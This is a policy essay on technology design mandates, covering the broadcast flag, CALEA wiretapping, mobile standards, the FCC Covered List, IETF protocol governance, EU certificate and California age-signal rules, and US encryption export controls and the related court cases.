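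Libraries and consumer groups challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down two months before it was due to take effect. With no specific statute to rely on, the FCC had invoked its *ancillary jurisdiction*, a power to make rules that help it carry out its other duties. That power exists only if the subject already falls within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire and radio. Judge Edwards (2005), in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that this authority covers a receiver only while it is receiving. The flag did nothing until the broadcast was over, so the FCC was regulating what people did with a programme they had already received.

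The court found support in earlier legislation. Congress had passed one law in 1962 to give the FCC power over television tuners and another in 1982 to let it require household electronics to resist interference. Neither would have been necessary if the FCC had always had general power over receivers. The agency admitted that it had never before used its ancillary jurisdiction over equipment manufacturers in this way.

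The case also shows how a design mandate can block lawful uses. Librarians at North Carolina State University were helping a professor put short, password-protected clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for students in a distance-learning course. The FCC did not dispute that this was legal, but the flag would probably have prevented it.

The decision is sometimes useful to opponents of technology rules because it denies the FCC any general power over consumer electronics, but it does not prevent Congress from granting that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* describes a 2006 proposal, in two bills, to expressly authorise the flag, but Congress did not enact it.

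### Building in wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the clearest American example of a design mandate for a whole network. Police used to tap a telephone by attaching equipment to its wire. Digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked Congress to make carriers ensure that court-ordered interception remained possible on their networks.

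Under the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier must ensure that its equipment, facilities or services have certain capabilities. There are four:

1. The carrier can isolate one subscriber's communications and let the authorities intercept them.
2. It can isolate call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, where this is reasonably available.
3. It can deliver both to the authorities at a place away from its own premises.
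4. It can do all this without alerting the target, and without compromising the privacy and security of other people's communications.

The duty applies even if the police never ask for a wiretap. The U.S. Code also requires manufacturers to supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable charge. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers modify older equipment.

The act limits the government's control over how carriers comply. Under the U.S. Code, it does not authorize law enforcement to require a specific design or to prohibit a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. The capability duties also exclude "information services", according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. A carrier need not decrypt messages that its customers encrypted themselves.

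Under a safe harbour in the FCC's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, carriers can satisfy the law by complying with an industry body's publicly available standards, such as J-STD-025. This leaves the design of exchanges to the industry, but the government can still contest the standards. The FBI gained considerable influence over what exchanges could do in this way. When the industry published J-STD-025 in 1997, the FBI complained that it lacked nine capabilities. The FCC ordered the industry to add six of them in 1999 and, after a court sent part of the decision back, confirmed them in 2002.

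The FCC extended CALEA in 2005 to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary network. The statute excluded information services, and the FCC classed broadband as one under the Communications Act. CALEA, however, has its own definition of a carrier, which can include a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. An appeals court accepted this reading in 2006, with Edwards dissenting. Messaging apps that do not connect to the telephone network remained outside the law. (The internet's main standards body had already refused, in 2000, to consider wiretapping requirements when designing its protocols.)

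If a network lets police isolate any subscriber's calls, an intruder may be able to do the same. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers activated dormant software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges that the manufacturer had built for lawful wiretapping. They used it to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

The American case is larger but harder to interpret. In 2024 US officials disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several major telephone companies. In November of that year, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign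 intelligence service can use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching.

The hackers probably got in through the known flaws in network equipment and poorly protected administrator accounts that officials described, not because of CALEA. Call records would have been there to steal even without a wiretap law. The mandate probably did harm by putting an especially valuable target inside networks that were already insecure. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, then withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman. Carriers remained obliged to build the wiretap capability throughout.

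### One mobile standard or several

European governments went much further when they chose a single standard for digital mobile phones. In the 1980s a French car phone didn't work in Germany because the two countries had incompatible analogue networks. European telephone administrations began work on a common digital system, GSM, in 1982. A 1987 directive required members of the European Community to reserve part of the 900-megahertz radio band for GSM, so an operator that wanted those frequencies had to build a GSM network. The first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991.

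In the United States, by contrast, the FCC had required a single analogue standard in the early 1980s but let operators choose their own digital technology. Operators adopted several incompatible systems, including GSM and a rival called CDMA, which the California company Qualcomm developed. Customers who changed operators often had to buy a new phone.

At first sight, figures from the International Telecommunication Union support the case for a common standard. In 2000 the United States had about 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Britain, Italy and Finland each had more than 70. The earlier generation fits the same pattern, but with the United States ahead. In 1993, when most American customers still used the single analogue standard, the United States had about six subscriptions per 100 people, compared with two in Germany and one in France.

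Other differences may explain much of the gap. American customers usually paid to make and receive mobile calls, while in most of Europe only the caller paid. Prepaid plans spread earlier in Europe, and Americans had cheap local calls at home. But many European countries still had a state telephone monopoly in the early 1990s, which could have held back mobile phones whatever the standard. GSM probably made roaming easier and gave manufacturers a large market, but we can't tell from the subscription figures how much of Europe's lead came from the mandate.

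Competition also produced CDMA, which might not have emerged under the mandate. CDMA let many calls share the same frequencies by giving each one its own code, and American operators adopted it although many engineers doubted it would work. In 1998 Europe's own standards body chose a wideband form of CDMA for the next generation of mobile networks, so Europe could have the benefits of one standard and still borrow from a country that had allowed several. If every government had required GSM, Qualcomm would have had far fewer places to prove its CDMA system. A common standard also spreads its defects widely, and GSM's defects included deliberately weakened ciphers.

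By the fourth generation, the contrast had mostly disappeared. The large American operators all chose the LTE standard without an order from the FCC.

### The Covered List

The FCC's newest equipment controls depend on a product's origin. A 2019 law requires the agency to publish a list of communications equipment and services that national security bodies consider an unacceptable risk. Since 2023 the FCC has refused to authorise new models of listed equipment, which keeps them out of the American market because most electronic products need authorisation before import or sale.

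The first entries, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies. The notice that the FCC (2026) published on 28 July contains the whole list to that date, and the entries have changed considerably:

| Date added | Equipment or services | What brings them onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE | The company |
| March 2021 | Cameras and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | The company, and use for public safety or other security purposes |
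| 2022 to 2024 | Kaspersky software; services from several Chinese telephone companies | The company |
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Mainly production abroad |
| March 2026 | Routers | Production abroad |
| July 2026 | International services from Digitalsystem Technology | The company |
| July 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robotic devices | Production abroad |

The early entries on the FCC's Covered List depend on who made the device, and for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua partly on how it is used, while the broadest recent entries depend on where it was made. Routers made in Taiwan or Germany are now listed along with those made in China, unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security approves them. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also describes a move from specific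 high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology.

The stated reasons concern what the equipment could do. The FCC (2026) cited network disruption, espionage and theft of intellectual property when it added routers in March. For inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid, the government feared that foreign companies could switch them off remotely. But a foreign-made router is covered until a department approves it, however secure it is, and an American one is not covered even if it is badly designed. Origin is a crude substitute for a security test, though it may be a sensible one where a supplier could send a malicious update after the test.

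The FCC soon made exceptions to these broad categories. It removed some drones and components within two weeks of listing them, and later removed toy drones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The definition of inverters also changed within a month. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), an August notice excluded inverters that cannot connect to the public grid, because the Department of War considered their risk only local.

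The robot entry mentions AI. It covers mobile ground robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds that have sensors, a network connection and control software, which Pillsbury notes may include model weights. A robot assembled in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced" if too many of its components come from abroad. Robot models that already had authorisation may stay on sale, and their makers may issue protective software updates until 2029.

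All this relies on the approval system that the FCC developed to prevent radio interference. The FCC (2025) has described its rules on covered equipment as significant changes to that system. If a test shows that a router emits too much radio energy, its maker can correct the fault, but no redesign will change which company made it. Opponents of licensing for AI models could fairly cite this history as evidence that a government may later use a narrow approval system for much broader purposes.

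The FCC has since extended the restrictions to parts. In July 2026 it voted to bar devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026), and the rules took effect on 13 October. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) describes the first refusals, nine days later, of a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, which the old rules allowed in otherwise lawful devices.

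## Have governments left the internet's open protocols alone?

Perault's claim that lawmakers put no burdens on TCP/IP, HTTP or SMTP is largely correct for the United States. Congress has never legislated on how TCP should divide a message or how a web server should answer a request. But the US government paid for the development of TCP/IP, required its own networks to use it, and later told federal agencies to buy products that used rival protocols. Governments have also put duties on companies that run parts of the internet or make the software people use to reach it.

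### How an open protocol changes

Most of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body with no formal membership. Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. An engineer with a proposal posts an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. A working group revises the draft until its chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. The rest of the IETF can then comment, and a steering group decides whether to approve the draft. The IETF publishes approved drafts as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs), which anyone can read for free. In a RAND study, Vermeer contrasts this openness with the more formal and closed procedures of older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

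RFCs are voluntary, and a protocol succeeds if programmers build it into their products. TCP is now part of Windows, Linux, Apple's systems and many other products. If a court ordered Microsoft to change TCP, Windows computers would still need the old version to communicate with other computers. An order to the IETF would achieve little more, because the IETF can publish a new specification but cannot make anyone install it. For example, it published the main specification for IPv6, a version of the Internet Protocol with many more addresses, in 1998, and only about half of Google's users connect over IPv6 today.

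A company that controls both ends of a connection can introduce a new protocol more easily. Google designed an alternative to TCP called QUIC, put it into its Chrome browser and servers, and was using it widely years before the IETF standardised it in 2021. A government that wants to change how the web works therefore has good reason to start with browser makers.

Of Perault's three examples, SMTP probably fits the argument best. The protocol does not check whether a sender's address is genuine, which makes spam and fraud easier. Congress responded in 2003 with the CAN-SPAM Act, which bans false sender information in commercial email and leaves SMTP as it was. Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national do-not-email registry. The commission advised against one in 2004, because spammers could have used it to find working addresses, and urged the industry to develop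 ways of authenticating senders. Engineers developed these methods, but many senders were slow to adopt them. In February 2024 two private companies, Google and Yahoo, placed a substantial burden on senders when they began to require authentication for bulk email to their users.

### The government as sponsor and customer

The US Defense Department funded the early work on TCP/IP, whose design Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published in 1974. In 1982 the department made it the standard for military networks and gave every site on the ARPANET, its research network, until 1 January 1983 to switch. The network's managers turned off the old protocol for a day in mid-1982 to show that they were serious. The department also paid for a version that ran on Unix, an operating system popular in universities. Its orders bound only users of its own networks, not the public, but together with the funding they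 gave TCP/IP a large lead over its competitors.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) then built a national backbone, NSFNET, that used TCP/IP. Its acceptable-use policy limited the backbone to research and education, so an important federal restriction on the early internet applied to its use. Perault credits the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992 with helping the internet grow. Most of that act concerns training technicians at community colleges, but one provision let the NSF support networks that carried substantial traffic for other purposes, if that traffic tended to make the networks better for research.

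Vermeer recounts that the NSF had its regional networks look for commercial customers, and that it stopped funding the backbone in 1995 and left it to private networks. The 1992 act helped open the internet to business, but it is poor evidence that Congress considered regulating TCP/IP and decided against it, because the act does not mention the protocol.

Federal policy at the time favoured a different set of protocols, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). International standards bodies had been developing OSI since the late 1970s, and many governments expected it to replace both TCP/IP and the incompatible systems that companies such as IBM sold. In 1988 the US Commerce Department issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) as Federal Information Processing Standard 146. From August 1990, federal agencies that bought new networks or major upgrades had to ask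 for OSI products.

GOSIP failed for practical reasons. OSI products arrived late and were often expensive and incomplete, while TCP/IP already worked and came free with many Unix systems. Agencies also needed to reach universities and companies that used TCP/IP. They could get waivers, and the rule let them buy TCP/IP as well, so some bought OSI software to comply and never used it. In 1995 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement and let agencies choose other open protocols, including the IETF's.

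The Defense Department's 1982 order had worked because the department controlled the network and had usable software ready. The government had neither advantage with GOSIP. If GOSIP had succeeded, the government would have replaced the internet's core standard through its own purchasing, without regulating any private user. Federal purchasing rules still favour particular protocols. For example, a 2020 memorandum required agencies to run at least 80% of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

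### The engineers' own policies

The IETF has taken positions on what governments may want from protocols. Its leaders issued the first, RFC 1984, in 1996, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. They opposed such restrictions, limits on the length of encryption keys, and schemes to give authorities copies of the keys. In 2015 the IETF designated the document a "best current practice".

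A few years later, as telephone calls began to move onto the internet, engineers asked whether new protocols should support wiretapping laws such as CALEA in the US. The IETF decided they should not, and explained why in RFC 2804 (2000). It reasoned that laws differ too much between countries for one global standard to satisfy them, and that extra functions would make protocols more complex and so less secure. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is right, and it encouraged anyone who built a wiretapping mechanism to publish the design. Engineers at Cisco, a network equipment company, published theirs in 2004 as RFC 3924.

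Vermeer cites the IETF's refusal of a US request for lawful access as an example of how private control of standards can limit a government's ability to protect its interests. The limit was not severe in this case, because carriers could buy routers with interception functions, and nobody had to change the Internet Protocol when the FCC extended CALEA to broadband in 2005.

The third policy, RFC 7258 (2014), followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In it, the IETF classed pervasive monitoring as a technical attack that protocol designers should make harder where they can, whoever carries it out. The IETF's next version of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hid more of the connection setup, including the website's certificate. Government surveillance did affect a core protocol, but in the opposite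 direction from what the agencies would have wanted.

### Rules for the people who run the network

Legislators can bypass the IETF by regulating the companies that operate its protocols. In 2011 the US Congress considered two bills against foreign websites that infringed copyright, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Both relied partly on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A court order would have required American internet providers to stop giving customers the addresses of listed sites.

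According to Whitt's *A Deference to Protocol* (2013), the engineers objected that people could easily get around the blocks, for instance by using a foreign DNS server, and that the blocks would cut off lawful material. They also objected that the plan conflicted with DNSSEC, a security extension that uses digital signatures to detect forged DNS answers. A computer checking the signatures could not have told a provider's legally required false answer from an attacker's. Whitt worked for a subsidiary of Google, which opposed SOPA, but 83 engineers made a similar case in a letter to Congress.

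The House Judiciary Committee heard no technical experts at its hearing on SOPA in November 2011. Neither SOPA nor its Senate counterpart, PIPA, reached a floor vote. Whitt attributes their defeat mainly to the protest of 18 January 2012, in which more than 100,000 websites took part and some fourteen million people emailed legislators. The engineers who objected to DNS blocking may deserve more credit than this suggests, because the bills' lead sponsors had backed away from it several days before the protest.

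Other countries went ahead with similar measures. Italy's Piracy Shield gives internet providers 30 minutes to block sites that rights holders report for showing pirated football and other content. In October 2024 the system blocked part of Google Drive, as one would expect from the engineers' argument.

Ukraine asked for a much larger intervention after Russia invaded in February 2022. It wrote to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the California non-profit that coordinates the top level of the DNS. The US Commerce Department had overseen ICANN under contract until 2016. Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru, to help cancel the certificates of websites that used them, and to shut down the DNS root servers in Russia. It argued that these steps would hinder Russian propaganda and cyberattacks.

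ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days. He said that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working, that it had no authority to impose sanctions, and that its agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. ICANN also could not cancel website certificates, which other organisations issue. If ICANN had agreed to the request, ordinary Russians would have lost access to many independent websites as well as official ones, and other governments would have had a reason to build a separate naming system.

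#### Website certificates in the European Union

Certificates are an easier target for regulators because a few browser makers decide which ones work. A secure website presents a certificate to show that it controls its domain name, and the browser accepts it only if it comes from an organisation that the browser maker trusts. In 2019, Kazakhstan's government told people to install a certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate.

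The European Union amended its electronic identification regulation, eIDAS, in 2024 to limit browser makers' discretion. Article 45 requires them to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from providers that national authorities have approved, and to display the identity of the website's owner in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years as browser providers. A browser maker may take precautions against a particular certificate or set of certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must then notify the authorities, who can ask it to end the precautions if they decide the certificate should keep its qualified status.

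Browser makers objected that they would have to trust providers that failed the browsers' own security checks. The law's recitals, or introductory passages, assure browser makers that they remain free to protect web security as they see fit, but *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) points out that recitals are not legally binding. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) studied the arguments on both sides and found that many depended on how the EU would implement the law.

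The implementation has turned out milder than the critics feared. Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* describes two options. In the first, the qualified certificate is also an ordinary TLS certificate and must meet the browser makers' usual requirements. In the second, the website keeps an ordinary certificate for encryption and uses a separate qualified certificate to identify its owner. A signed file links the two certificates, and the website sends the file's location to the browser in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies a web page. Under either option, browser makers can still apply their own standards to encryption.

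The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) allows both standalone and linked certificates and repeats the assurance about web security, again only in a recital. Its technical standards apply from 6 January 2027. Browser makers have already begun to comply. Mozilla announced that Firefox 153 checks and displays qualified certificates. That version came out on 21 July 2026, according to MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers* (2026). The developer keeler noted in *enable QWACs by default on desktop* that the change did not affect Firefox for Android. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, added the EU's lists of approved providers to its code for the same reason, according to *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome*.

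#### Age signals in California

California has chosen to regulate children's access to apps through operating systems. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, became law in October 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1856 amended it in September 2026 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating system must request the age or birth date of the device's main user. On request, it then sends app stores and app developers the user's age group, which is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Companies have until July 2027 to extend the system to devices that people set up earlier. The penalty for an intentional violation is up to $7,500 per affected child.

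The parent or other adult who sets up the account enters the age, and the law does not require proof. A developer that receives the signal legally counts as knowing the user's age range. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains, developers will no longer be able to ignore children using apps meant for older people. The law is a design mandate for operating systems, and it helps the state enforce its rules on how companies treat children.

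An April 2026 version of AB 1856 came closer to regulating the web's protocols. It would have required browsers to pass the age signal "in any technically feasible manner" to websites that are legally required to check ages. This would probably have meant a new HTTP header. The trade group TechNet had objected to an earlier draft that covered online services generally, arguing that these services have no uniform way to comply, whereas apps come through stores that can relay the signal. Legislators later dropped the provisions on browsers and websites.

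They also exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, modify and share it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had warned that the original law threatened open-source developers. The law would also have been hard to enforce against them, since anyone could remove the age question and distribute a new version. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after these changes but still considers the 2025 law a threat to privacy and anonymity.

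The table shows who had to act under each measure and what happened to the protocol.

| Measure | Who had to act | Effect on the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department order, 1982 | Sites on the ARPANET | TCP/IP replaced the older protocol on that network |
| GOSIP, 1988 | Federal agencies buying networks | None; TCP/IP prevailed |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2011 | Internet providers and others | None, as neither passed; blocking would have conflicted with DNSSEC |
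| Ukraine's request, 2022 | ICANN | None; ICANN would have changed the DNS's records, not its design |
| eIDAS Article 45, 2024 | Browser makers | TLS is unchanged; browsers make an extra check |
| AB 1043, 2025 | Operating system providers, app stores and developers | None; the signal uses the operating system's own interface |

Perault is therefore right that lawmakers have left the protocols almost untouched. But Article 45 and AB 1043 are technology rules, because they dictate features of browsers and operating systems. Lawmakers have also regulated the protocols so little partly because there was no suitable company to regulate. To change TCP, they would have had to persuade or compel thousands of manufacturers and network operators in many countries.

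### Export rules and open standards

US export law treats a published open standard differently from the drafts behind it. The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude information that is available to the public without restrictions, so anyone can download an RFC, including employees of companies under US export restrictions. But engineers share unfinished designs in meetings and emails before publication, and an American who does so may be transferring controlled technology to every foreign participant.

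This became a serious problem in May 2019, when BIS put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, software or technology. Huawei was a major participant in the bodies that write 5G and other standards. According to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, American companies worried that they might break the law just by attending a meeting with Huawei, and some limited their participation or stayed away. Huawei could still attend, so a rule meant to weaken the company risked giving it more influence over the standards.

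BIS took five years to work out a broad solution:

- In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that covered some work with Huawei on 5G standards, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024).
- In June 2020, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* let companies share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a licence.
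- In September 2022, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* extended this permission to other listed organisations and to some software.
- In July 2024, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* took certain technology and software outside the export regulations altogether when someone releases it for standards work.

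BIS decided that losing American leadership in standards was a greater danger than sharing what it called "low-level" technology with listed companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024). The four measures affected which engineers could safely discuss a protocol, but did not change any protocol.

Some members of Congress have wanted tighter limits on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began the project in 2010. Companies can design chips around it without paying for a licence, whereas they must pay to use Arm's instructions. Chinese companies have invested heavily in RISC-V, partly to reduce their dependence on Western technology. In 2023 Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign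 Affairs Committee, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V.

The Commerce Department told legislators in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks of RISC-V, but that it had to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that develop the standard. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cited earlier US restrictions on encryption as a warning against controls on open technologies such as RISC-V, according to an article by Matthew Eitel for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

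The organisation that maintains RISC-V had already moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about US trade restrictions. Its published specifications are available worldwide, so Chinese companies could still have built chips with the existing standard under McCaul's proposal. The proposal would also have made it harder for Americans to help write the next version.

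## What happened when the United States restricted exports of encryption?

Until January 2000, American companies generally needed a government licence to sell strong encryption abroad. These controls are hard to reconcile with the claim that American law has traditionally regulated only uses, because they were technology rules, which applied to the export of products that could keep information secret. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home and could send encrypted messages abroad, but they could not freely export the software that encrypted them.

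### Ideas could leave, products could not

The arms export rules had long covered cipher machines, but few people outside governments and armies wanted them. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, describes how demand widened in the 1970s. Banks and universities were acquiring computers, and in 1976 the US government announced a cipher for general use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Academics also began to publish important discoveries about encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to restrict their research but had no law to rely on. In 1980 the Justice Department concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. Researchers accepted a voluntary scheme instead, and by 1982 they had sent the NSA 25 papers for review before publication.

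The export rules blocked American encryption products but not American ideas about encryption. Foreign companies read the published description of DES and built their own versions.

Encryption products stayed on the State Department's Munitions List, which also covered tanks and body armour. The list included any software able to keep information confidential. A company unsure about a product could ask the department for a ruling.

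The main exception was for mass-market software with weak keys. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who later sued over the controls, writes on the blog cr.yp.to that this exception came from a public agreement between the government and a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. It covered two ciphers from the company RSA, with 40-bit keys. The government also treated software for protecting financial information more leniently.

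Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions of their products for foreign customers, with the encryption weakened or removed, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written for a think tank that favours strong encryption. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one at home as well, so the export restrictions also reduced the security of Americans.

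### What a 40-bit key means

A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. In 1998 the digital-rights group EFF spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that tried about 90 billion DES keys a second. The table shows how long trying every key would take at that speed.

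| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | About 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | About 9 days |
| 64 bits | About 18 quintillion | About 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

An attacker trying keys one by one will on average find the right one after trying half of the possible keys. EFF's machine cracked a 56-bit DES message in 56 hours, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *From Clipper to Key Recovery* (2005), which means it found the key after trying about a quarter of them.

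People broke 40-bit keys without special machines, though the government had called that length adequate for commerce. In August 1995, researchers in Sweden and Britain, and another in France, broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's browser with groups of ordinary workstations running for eight days. A student at MIT did the same the following January with one graphics workstation.

Lotus negotiated an unusual compromise in 1996. The international edition of its Notes software used 64-bit keys, but the program attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while any other attacker had to search for all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work.

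### From 40 bits to almost no limit

Officials were willing to allow longer keys if the government could obtain them. In 1995, after the failure of the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption chip for telephones, they proposed letting companies export stronger products that included *key escrow*. Under key escrow, a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that authorities can get it. Companies disliked the idea, and officials began to call it "key recovery".

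In late 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products immediately if they presented a plan to add key recovery within two years. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The administration also moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS. Companies thought Commerce would listen to them more than State had, but they still needed its permission to export.

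In September 1998 the administration stopped asking for key-recovery plans for 56-bit products, two months after EFF showed how easily someone could crack them. A year later it announced that it would let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length, and the new regulations took effect in January 2000. By then 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

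The United States still regulates encryption exports, but the rules rarely stop a sale. Companies can export most consumer products without a licence. Many other products qualify for a *licence exception* called ENC, which lets a company export without applying for an individual licence if it meets certain conditions. For sensitive products, such as some network equipment, the company must first send BIS technical details and wait 30 days. Exports to embargoed countries generally still need a licence, as do some sales to foreign governments.

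The rules for published source code are lighter still. From 2000, programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the Commerce Department and the NSA. Since 2021, they have had to do so only if the code uses "non-standard" cryptography, which essentially means proprietary or unpublished methods.

### Is source code speech?

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. People posted it only on American websites and servers, but foreigners could download it, and the Justice Department spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. It closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges, so no court ruled on the question. Books could be exported freely, so supporters of PGP then printed the source code of a later version, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

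In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department let him export the book but not a diskette containing the same code, and Karn challenged that distinction in court.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He upheld the control because the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and was not trying to suppress an idea. A rule with no such aim of suppression needs only to serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad, but the judge treated this as a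 disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not review. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. An appeals court sent the case back to the district court in 1997, after the rules had moved to the Commerce Department.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the government controlled ciphers but not *one-way hash functions*, which turn any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that a hash function could serve as the core of a cipher. The source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything on its own. The State Department still classed it as a munition and at first wanted him to get a licence even for his academic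 paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence was therefore a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which US courts rarely accept. The licensing system had few safeguards, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once an application reached the President, and no court could review their final decision.

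The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. The majority replied that speech keeps its protection even when it is also functional, and that programmers also write source code for people to read. Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein was expressing ideas, but pointed out that most people who obtain encryption code want a working tool and have no interest in discussing it. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work, but could not have them struck down as a whole.

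The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would lift most of the controls, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the regulations and the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

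Bernstein still objected to the new rules, partly because he would have to notify two agencies when he published code online but not when he published it on paper. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said the government would not use the rules to prosecute legitimate researchers, according to McCullagh (2003), *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*. The judge dismissed the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says Bernstein lacked standing, while his own account on cr.yp.to says the dispute was not ripe. On either ground, the judge did not have to decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

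The most important appellate ruling still in force is *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

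Junger's victory was limited. The judges said that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them. The judges did not decide whether it had done so, and sent the case back because the regulations had changed.

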